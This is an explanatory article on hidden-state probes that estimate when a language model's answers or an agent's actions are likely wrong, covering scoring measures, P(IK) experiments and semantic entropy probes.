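# Hidden-state probes that predict when a language model's answer or forecast is wrong

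## What a hidden-state probe is and how its warnings are scored

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text to estimate how likely the model's output is to be wrong. The output may be an answer to a quiz question, a forecast of an event, or an action that a software agent is about to take. Researchers train the probe on examples whose outcomes they already know, without changing the language model.

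Such estimates are needed because language models tend to state wrong answers as fluently and confidently as right ones, and the problem persists in stronger models. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and penalises a wrong guess more than an admission of ignorance (Artificial Analysis, 2025). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second in the firm's overall index in November 2026, guessed 59% of the time when it could not answer correctly.

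A user can also get a warning by asking the model how sure it is, or by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Repeated sampling works well, but Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that it needs five to ten answers per question, which multiplies the computation accordingly. A probe needs only the one pass that the model makes anyway.

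In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) described an influential early probe. They trained a small neural network on the internal activations of two open models to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on topics absent from its training data. Using the best layer of each model, the probe averaged 71% accuracy on one and 83% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

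### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token, which the next layer updates. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, written h. The two models Azaria and Mitchell used each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a question of 20 tokens produces 640 hidden states containing more than 2.6 million numbers. The model uses the last layer's vector for the latest token to compute probabilities for the next token. The software that runs the model normally discards the hidden states after using them.

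In these models, a token's vector can include information from all earlier tokens but no later ones. A single vector can therefore be enough for a probe, since the hidden state at the last token of a question can carry information about the whole question, and the hidden state at the last token of an answer can carry information about both the question and the answer.

Researchers choose which layer to read by trial and error. The last layer may not be the best one, because it is largely devoted to choosing the next word. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results on prepared statements from layer 20 in Meta's OPT-6.7b and layer 16 in LLAMA2-7b. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, layer 28 worked best, and they had no explanation for the change. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use probes to stop failing agents early. After a preliminary sweep over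 layers, they chose 14, 20 and 28 for three different models, and they note that new data may require choosing the layer again.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe, and the usual one, is a single formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant that shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. The output p is the estimated probability that the label is "yes", for instance that the answer is right. With 4,096 numbers in h, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values.

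To fit w and b, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves h for each at a chosen layer and token, and marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the total penalty, where a right answer adds −log p and a wrong one adds −log(1 − p). The probe's confident mistakes are therefore penalised more heavily, with a wrong answer adding 4.6 at p = 0.99 but 0.69 at p = 0.5. Most studies also add a small penalty for large weights, so that the probe is less likely to fit oddities of the training set. Fitting changes only w and b, so the model's answers stay the same. Kossen and colleagues fitted their probes using an off-the-shelf logistic regression with default settings.

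Some probes are more complex. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) combine the hidden states of many tokens, in the simplest case by averaging them, and then apply the same kind of linear readout.

A classifier with thousands of weights can fit noise, so its accuracy should be measured on examples held back from training. To check for memorisation, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels at random and trained their network again. It reached 62.5% accuracy on the shuffled training data, compared with 86.4% on the real labels, so some of the fit was memorisation but much of it was not. Good accuracy on held-out examples shows only that the hidden states contain something that correlates with errors in that dataset, which might be the model's uncertainty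 or the subject of the question.

Running a probe adds little computation because the language model has already produced the hidden states. A model with seven billion weights performs roughly seven billion multiplications for each token, while a linear probe adds about four thousand in total. More complex probes can also be fast. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), which combines activations from several layers, measured an extra 0.3 milliseconds per token and 18.4 megabytes of temporary memory. Extracting the hidden states from a production system can be more trouble than running the probe. Ruan and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can export hidden states from selected layers while it runs, but the documented method writes them to shared storage and requires one of the program's processing options to be off. They counted the tokens their method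 saved but did not measure time or money.

### Label, position and test data

Two probes with the same formula can measure quite different things, depending on what the researchers trained them to predict.

An accuracy probe learns from labels that mark each answer right or wrong, so it needs an answer key. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict whether the model's sampled answers to a question differ widely in meaning, so it needs extra samples during training but no key. For agents, Ruan and colleagues label every round of an episode (one complete attempt at a task, over several rounds of action and observation) by whether the episode ended in failure. A probe reading round 1 of a 20-round episode is therefore predicting an outcome that may depend on events many rounds later, including some that can't be predicted from the information available in round 1.

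The token position matters just as much. Kossen and colleagues compare the last token of the question, before the model has produced anything, with a token at the end of the answer. Probes at the early position were slightly worse at predicting semantic entropy, but they allow a system to decline a question before generating any text. If a model answers the same question ten times, however, the hidden state at the end of the question is the same each time, and so is the probe's score. Such a probe can identify questions the model tends to get wrong, but identifying which of the ten answers is wrong requires a reading taken after the answers have begun to diverge. P(IK), the estimated probability that a model will answer a given question correctly, comes from the early position. Ruan and colleagues take their reading at the last token of each action the agent writes.

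A probe's score also depends on how much the test data differ from the training data, a difference called distribution shift. For a probe trained on general trivia, new questions from the same quiz dataset are hardly a shift at all, while medical questions are a larger one. Ruan and colleagues never let attempts at one task appear in both training and test data, which prevents a probe from scoring well by recognising tasks. But their test tasks come from the same environments as the training tasks, and they say that transfer to a new environment without retraining remains untested. Inputs in deployment rarely match the training set, so a result on familiar data is best read as an upper limit on how well the probe will do elsewhere.

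### Ranking errors and getting the probabilities right

Suppose a probe scores four answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, where each score estimates the probability that the answer is right. Only the first and third answers are right.

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two right answers and two wrong ones here make four pairs. The right answer at 0.9 scores higher than both wrong ones, and the right answer at 0.4 scores higher than the wrong one at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.8. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

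The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The table shows the calculation for the original probabilities and for the same probabilities cut in half.

| Answer | Outcome | Score | Squared error | Halved score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
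| Second | wrong | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Third | right | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Fourth | wrong | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mean | | | 0.2625 | | 0.278 |

Halving the scores changes the Brier score from 0.2625 to 0.278 but leaves AUROC at 0.75, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as Sarfati and colleagues explain. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in the glossary of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that always predicting 0.5 earns a Brier score of 0.25. Both Brier scores here are worse than that, so a probe can rank answers fairly well and still give worse probabilities than a constant 0.5.

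Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If scores are calibrated, about 70% of the answers scored near 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration with one number. To compute it, researchers sort the scores into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. If the four answers in the toy example are split into two bins of two, the average score is 0.85 in the upper bin and 0.30 in the lower. Half the answers in each bin are right, so the gaps are 0.35 and 0.20, and the ECE is their mean, 0.275. Halving the scores improves the ECE to about 0.21, although it makes the Brier score worse. Four answers are far too few for a meaningful ECE, but the disagreement is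 a reason not to rely on a single measure.

Good calibration does not guarantee that a probe is useful, either. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, a probe that returns 0.7 every time has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

AUROC does not reflect how rare errors are, a weakness that matters for agents. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of bad actions and goes off on 10% of good ones. If one action in a hundred is bad, 1,000 actions will produce 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to the rare class. The chance level for this measure is the share of bad steps in the data.

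The other weakness appears when attempts at many tasks are pooled. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) consider two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the individual attempts and assigns each task its failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 attempts. Within either task it gets exactly 0.500, because all ten attempts have the same score. The 0.900 therefore reflects only which task is harder. Testing whether a probe detects errors as such requires a within-task comparison, which compares right and wrong attempts at the same task.

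### Why a fixed alarm threshold can fail

AUROC is calculated without a cut-off, but a system that issues warnings has to use one. For example, it might flag any answer scoring below 0.5. With the original scores for the four answers above, it flags the third and fourth, one of which is correct, and misses the second, which is wrong. With the halved scores, the ranking is unchanged, but the system flags all four answers, so its warnings no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

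Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on prepared true and false statements, then applied it to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. With last-layer activations the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 was only 0.62. The classifier had labelled about 70% of the sentences as true when fewer than half were. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which averaged about 0.87, and accuracy on the rest rose to 0.71. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that on new kinds of task, P(IK) still separated the questions their models could answer from those they could not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

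The usual ways of setting a threshold do not prevent extra false alarms when conditions change. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* sets the alarm at the 95th percentile of the scores from a clean calibration run, so about 5% of those steps exceed it. If unfamiliar lighting raises every score slightly, the alarm rate rises whether or not the robot is doing worse. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which also studies robots but does not probe hidden states, uses a statistical method that caps the false-alarm rate. That guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. The study applies the same threshold to altered tasks and tests how well it works there.

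A miscalibrated probe is often easy to repair. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* cut its ECE from 0.142 to 0.031 with a correction fitted on separate validation data. But this kind of repair requires labelled examples. Azaria and Mitchell used about 74 fact-checked sentences from the new source to set a new cut-off, and Ruan and colleagues say that both the probe and its thresholds need to be updated with labelled data after a distribution shift. An agent new to an environment has no such examples and can collect them only by acting.

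### Warnings before an action

For an agent, the statement that may be wrong is often a consequence prediction, which is a model's statement, made before acting, of what state the environment will be in after the action. WebShop, one of the test environments that Ruan and colleagues use, is a simulated shop in which an agent searches, clicks on products and options, and buys an item to match a request. In a shop like this, an agent might be asked to buy a blue cotton shirt in size medium. Before clicking "buy", it predicts that the order will contain one blue shirt, size medium. But choosing the colour has reset the size to small without the agent knowing, so the prediction is false, and the order page will show the error just after the click.

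A warning that arrives after the click has lost most of its value, because the mistake is already visible in the environment and the shirt has been ordered. Before the click, a low probe score could have made the agent take a few seconds to check the basket or ask the user. Early warning matters even more when the agent is about to delete a file or send an email, since those actions may be impossible to undo. The probe should therefore be read after the model has written its prediction and proposed action, but before any software carries out the action. This is possible because the hidden states already exist at that point.

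A label for false predictions about an action's consequences would also be narrower than one for failed episodes. An agent can predict the result of every step correctly and still buy the wrong shirt because it misread the request. It can also recover from a false prediction and finish the task. In both cases, a probe for false predictions would disagree with a probe for episode failure.

Fitting and running a probe requires access to the model's hidden states. A company that sells a model through an online interface returns text, and in some cases token probabilities, but not hidden states. Customers and outside researchers therefore cannot fit a probe to GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI could. Published experiments rely heavily on open models that anyone can download, many of them much smaller. *Grounding Probes* (2026) partly avoids this problem by feeding a finished response to a separate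 open model, an "observer" with between 3 and 14 billion weights, and probing the observer's hidden states. This works on text from any source but requires running a second model, and it cannot detect uncertainty that was present in the first model's hidden states but left no trace in the text.

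## P(IK): training a model to predict whether it knows the answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a language model can learn to predict which questions it will answer correctly. Many later probing studies build on their results. They used four of the company's models, with between 800 million and 52 billion weights, and most of the figures below come from the largest, known as 52B. These models had been trained to continue text but not trained further to act as chat assistants. The researchers warn that this further training tends to disrupt calibration and may make some of their methods less effective.

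### Judging an answer and judging a question

The experiments measured two probabilities, P(True) and P(IK). P(True) is the probability that one particular answer is correct. For example, if the model has answered "James Monroe" to a question about the third president of the United States, the researchers put the question and the answer into a new prompt, add the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and record the probability the model gives to "(A)". P(IK) is the probability, estimated from the question alone, that an answer sampled from the model will be correct.

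P(True) therefore concerns a fact about the world, which any model that knows some American history could judge. P(IK) depends on which model is being asked, because one model may know who the third president was when another does not.

P(True) depended heavily on the prompt. Without examples from the same task, scores were typically close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than ranking. On short-answer tasks, performance also improved when the prompt listed five answers sampled from the model, such as "James Monroe" and "Thomas Jefferson". This helped less with long answers such as computer programs. At every size, models judged small models' answers more accurately than large models' answers, which suggests that a more capable model's mistakes are harder to catch.

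Kadavath and colleagues also tried a signal that requires no judgement from the model: the entropy of the distribution of 200 sampled answers to each question, which is high when the answers vary widely. On trivia, answers were more often correct when entropy was low. On programming problems, entropy became less informative as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

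### Training the classifier

To get labels for P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and sampled 30 answers to each from the model. They sampled at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. The prompt also included ten other trivia questions with their answers to keep the format consistent, because a program marked the answers by comparing text.

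If 20 of the 30 answers to a question were right, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know". With the same logarithmic penalty as for a linear probe, the total for this question is

−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

This total is smallest at p = 20/30, or about 0.67. The copies therefore act together as a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1, and the classifier learns to predict the model's success rate on each question. Contradictory labels for the same question also make training noisy. The team found that unusually large batches helped, and used batches of 7,680 examples, equal to 256 questions with 30 examples each.

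The prediction comes from a value head, a small extra output that turns the hidden state at a token into a single score. It can produce a score at any token, but the team trained it only at the last token of the question and reported results from that token. They also considered training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, hoping this version would adapt to new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the value head.

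Kadavath and colleagues finetuned the whole model together with the value head, so training could adjust all 52 billion weights. Finetuning can therefore add information to the hidden states that a linear probe on the frozen model could not have used. The results show how well a model can learn to predict its own success, but not how well a probe on the original model would have done. The finetuned copy also differs slightly from the model that gave the 30 answers, so anyone who wants the original model's answers and P(IK) scores for them has to run both models.

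P(IK) can also be high when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, because it measures how likely the model is to answer correctly. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the team the example of asking a model to name a composite (non-prime) whole number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so a perfect classifier would return about 0.75 even if the model didn't know what a composite number was.

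### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The team trained one 52B classifier on TriviaQA alone and tested it on held-out trivia and four other tasks: arithmetic, from single-digit sums to calculations such as 622 × 363 − 596; LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage of fiction; writing the body of a Python function, which then has to pass tests; and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. The team trained a second classifier on all of these tasks except GSM8K. To calculate AUROC, the team counted a question as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

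| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, although its training included no arithmetic. This is probably because the size of the numbers shows how hard a sum is. LAMBADA passages have no equally visible sign of difficulty, and the classifier's AUROC on them was only 0.606.

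On arithmetic, the trivia classifier ranked questions well but gave poor probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. Scores that are too low can still be in the right order, like the halved scores in the earlier four-answer example, and the trivia classifier tended to give scores that were too low on new tasks. When the training data included arithmetic, the Brier score fell to 0.042.

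On LAMBADA, the trivia classifier predicted such uniformly low probabilities that it did much worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. Its Brier score was 0.431, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.66 between the predicted probability and the outcome. Training on LAMBADA questions lowered the Brier score to 0.108 and raised the AUROC to 0.853. This helps someone who has labelled LAMBADA questions, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would do on the next unfamiliar task.

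GSM8K is more informative on that point, because neither classifier was trained on it. Broader training raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, still well below the results on the tasks in the training data. The classifier trained only on trivia gave scores that were mostly too low, while the one trained on four tasks gave scores that were too high, so a correction that suited the first would have made the second worse. The Brier scores for GSM8K deserve little weight, as Kadavath and colleagues note. The model failed most of these problems, so a classifier could get a fairly good Brier score by giving nearly all of them a low probability.

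The team trained classifiers of all four sizes on trivia, and the larger ones generally had higher AUROC on the new tasks of arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. The team ran GSM8K only at 52B because it was too hard for the smaller models.

### Source articles and hints

Adding the answer to the prompt can raise P(IK), which suggests that the score doesn't depend only on the subject of the question. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the 52B classifier returned 18%. The score rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, even though the classifier had trained only on questions without articles.

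TriviaQA questions come with relevant Wikipedia articles, and adding these to the prompt also raised the score on average. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The score seems to reflect both what the model has memorised and what it can find in its prompt. But every article in this comparison was relevant, so the classifier may have responded partly to the presence of text on the right topic.

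The experiments with GSM8K hints are a better check, because they included misleading and irrelevant text. The researchers first added part of a worked solution to each problem and found that P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of it. The effect was more consistent in the classifier trained on four tasks than in the one trained on trivia. They then gave the four-task classifier complete hints of three kinds:

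- Good hints were correct worked solutions.
- Bad hints were pieces of reasoning by the 52B model itself that had ended in a wrong answer.
- Irrelevant hints were solutions to other problems.

Good hints produced the highest P(IK) scores. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK), so extra text alone does not explain the increase from good hints. Bad hints scored lower than good ones, but their scores were still somewhat too high. A solution to a different problem is easier to spot than a faulty step in a solution to the right one. Of the three types, bad hints are also the closest to what an agent encounters in practice, because its prompt fills up with its own earlier reasoning, including the mistakes.

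### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

A classifier could do well on all these tests without any information specific to the model. Most models get obscure trivia questions wrong, so a classifier that recognised obscurity would score well for any of them. Kadavath and colleagues tried to determine whether the classifier used model-specific information or only recognised obscure questions by comparing two 12B models with the same design but different training data. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. Model B was trained on one pass through that dataset, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

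The researchers finetuned two models, A and B, to predict their own success on TriviaQA, then compared their predictions on the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right. A averaged 0.463 on those questions and 0.408 on the ones only B got right, while B averaged 0.477 on its own set and 0.409 on A's.

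Each classifier gave higher scores to the questions its own model could answer. This is evidence of model-specific information, because classifiers that measured only difficulty should have agreed about which set was harder. But the differences are only about 0.06, and the scores for the two sets overlap heavily. Even on the questions a model got right, its average P(IK) was below 0.5.

The difference could also have a simpler explanation. A classifier trained on A's results could learn that A is good at geography and bad at opera, without any special access to what A knows. To test this explanation, the team trained classifiers on A's results starting from model A and, separately, from model B, and did the same with B's results. If a model had special access to its own knowledge, it should be the better starting point for predicting its own results.

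| Starting model | Predicting A's results (AUROC / Brier score) | Predicting B's results (AUROC / Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 / 0.1491 | 0.8460 / 0.1582 |
| B | 0.8631 / 0.1497 | 0.8717 / 0.1443 |

The starting model made no difference when predicting A's results, but for B's results, starting from B gave an AUROC 0.026 higher than starting from A. B may have been a slightly better starting point for any prediction, which would hide A's advantage in predicting its own results and exaggerate B's. Averaging the two differences removes that effect and leaves a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013, which is very small next to the roughly 0.36 by which all of these classifiers exceed chance.

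Later work with larger models found even less advantage for a model predicting its own success. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, finetuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict success on MMLU, a collection of exam-style multiple-choice questions. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. When the predictor also saw the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU against Llama's 78.3%. Knowing the facts helps a model judge a finished answer, as in P(True), whichever model wrote it.

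*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) also tested questions on which two models disagree, but used probes on frozen models. A model's own hidden states gave a small advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics. This fits the earlier result from models A and B, which also came from trivia. P(IK) probably reflects mostly difficulty that any similar model could detect, and to a lesser extent which facts a particular model has stored.

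### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Part of that addition may come from a mechanism that registers whether a name is familiar. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, discusses the P(IK) results alongside an earlier case study by Anthropic researchers, in which the mechanism for recognizing known entities appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. Lindsey concludes that a model can answer questions about its own knowledge without examining the internal process that produces the answer.

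In the case study's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, components that favour declining to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. This mechanism failed when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name was familiar, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When the researchers strongly inhibited the components for familiar names, the model declined instead.

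In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found similar components in open models using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some components were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. Strengthening an "unknown" component in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, made it refuse almost all of 100 test questions. Strengthening a "known" component made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

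However, recognition and retrieval are not fully independent. Ferrando and colleagues also found that strengthening the "unknown" component reduced the model's attention to the name, which reduced the flow of facts from the name to the answer. But recognizing a name does not show whether the model has retrieved the right fact. Recognition also does not reliably keep models from answering questions about unfamiliar names. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models often answer questions about invented entities, and placed the made-up Tedoso Hall in the United States.

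A signal based on familiarity should detect errors about obscure subjects well and errors about famous ones badly. To test this, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted a model's wrong answers into two groups by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the error came from an association with the subject, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". A small change meant the model was guessing and made little use of the name.

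For LLaMA-3-8B, existing detection methods separated the guesses from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors based on an association, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, at worst no better than chance. The sorting explains some of this difference, since it selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues found that these errors also resembled correct answers when they disturbed the hidden states directly, a test that played no part in the sorting. Association errors were also concentrated among popular subjects, making up about 1% of all errors on the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and nearly 30% on the most-viewed.

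Kadavath and colleagues did not study which internal features their classifier used, so its link to this mechanism is a guess. If P(IK) relies on familiarity, it will be high for a well-known subject even when the model has the particular fact wrong. An agent could make a similar mistake in an online shop that looks like many others but has one button that works differently. Finetuning only partly solved the problem when Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they would otherwise get wrong and still answer those they got right. The models learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had led to guesses, but only 33% of those where a familiar association had led to the wrong answer.

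## Semantic entropy probes: predicting disagreement without sampling

Unlike P(IK), a semantic entropy probe (SEP) can be trained without an answer key, because it learns to predict whether a model would give conflicting answers if asked the same question several times. Kossen and colleagues introduced SEPs in 2024 and found that they detected errors on new kinds of question better than accuracy probes did, but later experiments have not clearly confirmed this. Because SEPs are trained to predict conflicting answers, they can miss an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

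### From ten answers to one number

A model that doesn't know an answer often makes one up, and gives a different one the next time it is asked. The Oxford group OATML, which developed semantic entropy, calls these errors confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Counting different wordings is a poor way to find them, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem when they tried plain entropy on computer programs.

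Semantic entropy counts meanings instead. Kossen and colleagues sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1 and sort them into groups with the same meaning. For short answers, a separate language model called DeBERTa checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the one is true, the other must be true as well. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. The entropy then depends on the share of the answers in each group:

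H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the terms −p ln p are 0.3065, 0.3612 and 0.2303. Their sum, the semantic entropy, is 0.898 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). The maximum for ten answers is 2.303, when all ten differ in meaning, and the minimum is 0, when all ten have the same meaning, even if they are wrong.

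Kossen and colleagues' printed formula for the shares mistakenly divides by the number of groups, which would make the shares in this example 2, 1 and 0.33. Their text correctly describes each share as the fraction of the sampled answers in that group.

Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but counting works about as well. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compared how well the two versions detect errors by Google's Gemma-7B. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.788 with counting and 0.787 with weighting, and on four other datasets the two differed by at most 0.005.

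The method can group answers incorrectly. In one of OATML's examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put these compatible answers in separate groups and overestimated the uncertainty. In another example, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

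Grouping the answers also adds computation. If each new answer needs a comparison with only one member of each existing group, ten matching answers require nine comparisons, while ten that all conflict with one another require 45. OATML estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. SEPs are meant to avoid this extra computation.

### How to train the probe

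For each training question, Kossen and colleagues have the model produce one answer greedily, always taking the most likely next token, and save the hidden states. They then sample the ten further answers and compute the semantic entropy. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from the saved hidden state whether the entropy is high or low.

To label each question's entropy "low" or "high", the researchers choose the threshold that minimizes the total squared distance between the scores and the average on their side. Suppose four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 gives averages of 0.15 and 1.2 and a total of 0.225. A threshold between 0 and 0.3 raises the total to 0.72, and one between 0.9 and 1.5 raises it to 0.42, so the first two questions are labeled "low" and the other two "high". Splitting the questions into equal halves worked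 almost as well. Soft labels, which keep more detail from the scores, brought no improvement in early tests.

"High" semantic entropy therefore means high relative to the questions in the training set. A threshold set on an easy dataset may be much lower than one set on a hard dataset. This doesn't harm a ranking, but it is another reason not to treat the probe's output on new data as a probability of error.

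The label comes from the ten other samples, so it doesn't depend on what the greedy answer says or on whether the probe reads the end of the question or the end of that answer. Training therefore doesn't reward a SEP for distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, even when it reads the hidden state after the answer.

For their main results, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of the five adjacent layers that worked best on familiar data. In Llama-2-7B, these were layers 28 to 32 for the SEP and 18 to 22 for the accuracy probe. Five layers of 4,096 numbers give the probe 20,480 inputs, about ten times the 2,000 examples in the short-answer training set, so the probe relies heavily on the penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. For longer answers, they used 1,000 training examples.

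More training examples would be easy to get, since any collection of questions will do. Kossen and colleagues suggest that another language model could write the questions. Training an accuracy probe also requires the correct answer to each question.

### Whether the probe really tracks entropy

The experiments used four question-answering datasets: TriviaQA; SQuAD, which draws its questions from Wikipedia passages; NQ Open, which contains questions typed into Google; and BioASQ, which is biomedical. They tested open models from 2023 and 2024 that have 3.8 billion to 70 billion weights and are far behind today's. For short answers, the probes separated high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Later layers generally worked better, but when the models had to answer in a full sentence, the best layer was more often an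 intermediate one.

Question format explains some of the highest scores. On BioASQ, the probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even when it read early layers, where a model has done little processing. Kossen and colleagues traced this to the dataset's many yes-no questions. Yes-or-no answers fall into at most two groups, so the entropy can't exceed 0.693. A probe can therefore predict low entropy by detecting the question's form, without any information about the model's knowledge.

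Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions preceded by passages containing the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% without the passages to 78% with them, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Six equally common answers would give an entropy of about 1.8, while an eight-to-two split gives 0.50, so the model had gone from near-guesswork to fairly consistent answers. The SEP's predicted probability of high entropy clustered around 0.9 without the passages and fell when they were added, although the probe had never been trained on questions with passages.

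The probe's output changed while the question stayed the same, so the probe must respond to more than the question's form or subject. But every passage was relevant, so a SEP might be responding partly to the presence of a passage. Kadavath and colleagues controlled for this by also testing irrelevant text, which lowered P(IK). The 26% starting accuracy is also odd, because Kossen and colleagues elsewhere list 64.8% for the same model on TriviaQA. The conditions in this test must have been unusually hard for the model, which left more room for the passages to improve its accuracy.

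### Detecting errors on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Kossen and colleagues used SEPs to detect errors by treating high predicted entropy as a sign that the greedy answer was wrong. They compared SEPs with accuracy probes trained on the same number of examples. On questions from the training dataset, neither kind of probe was clearly better, even though the SEPs were trained without an answer key. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the SEP's average AUROC ranged from 0.020 below the accuracy probe's to 0.028 above it.

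The SEP was ahead in all six comparisons on datasets not in the training data. The table gives its average lead and the standard error across tasks.

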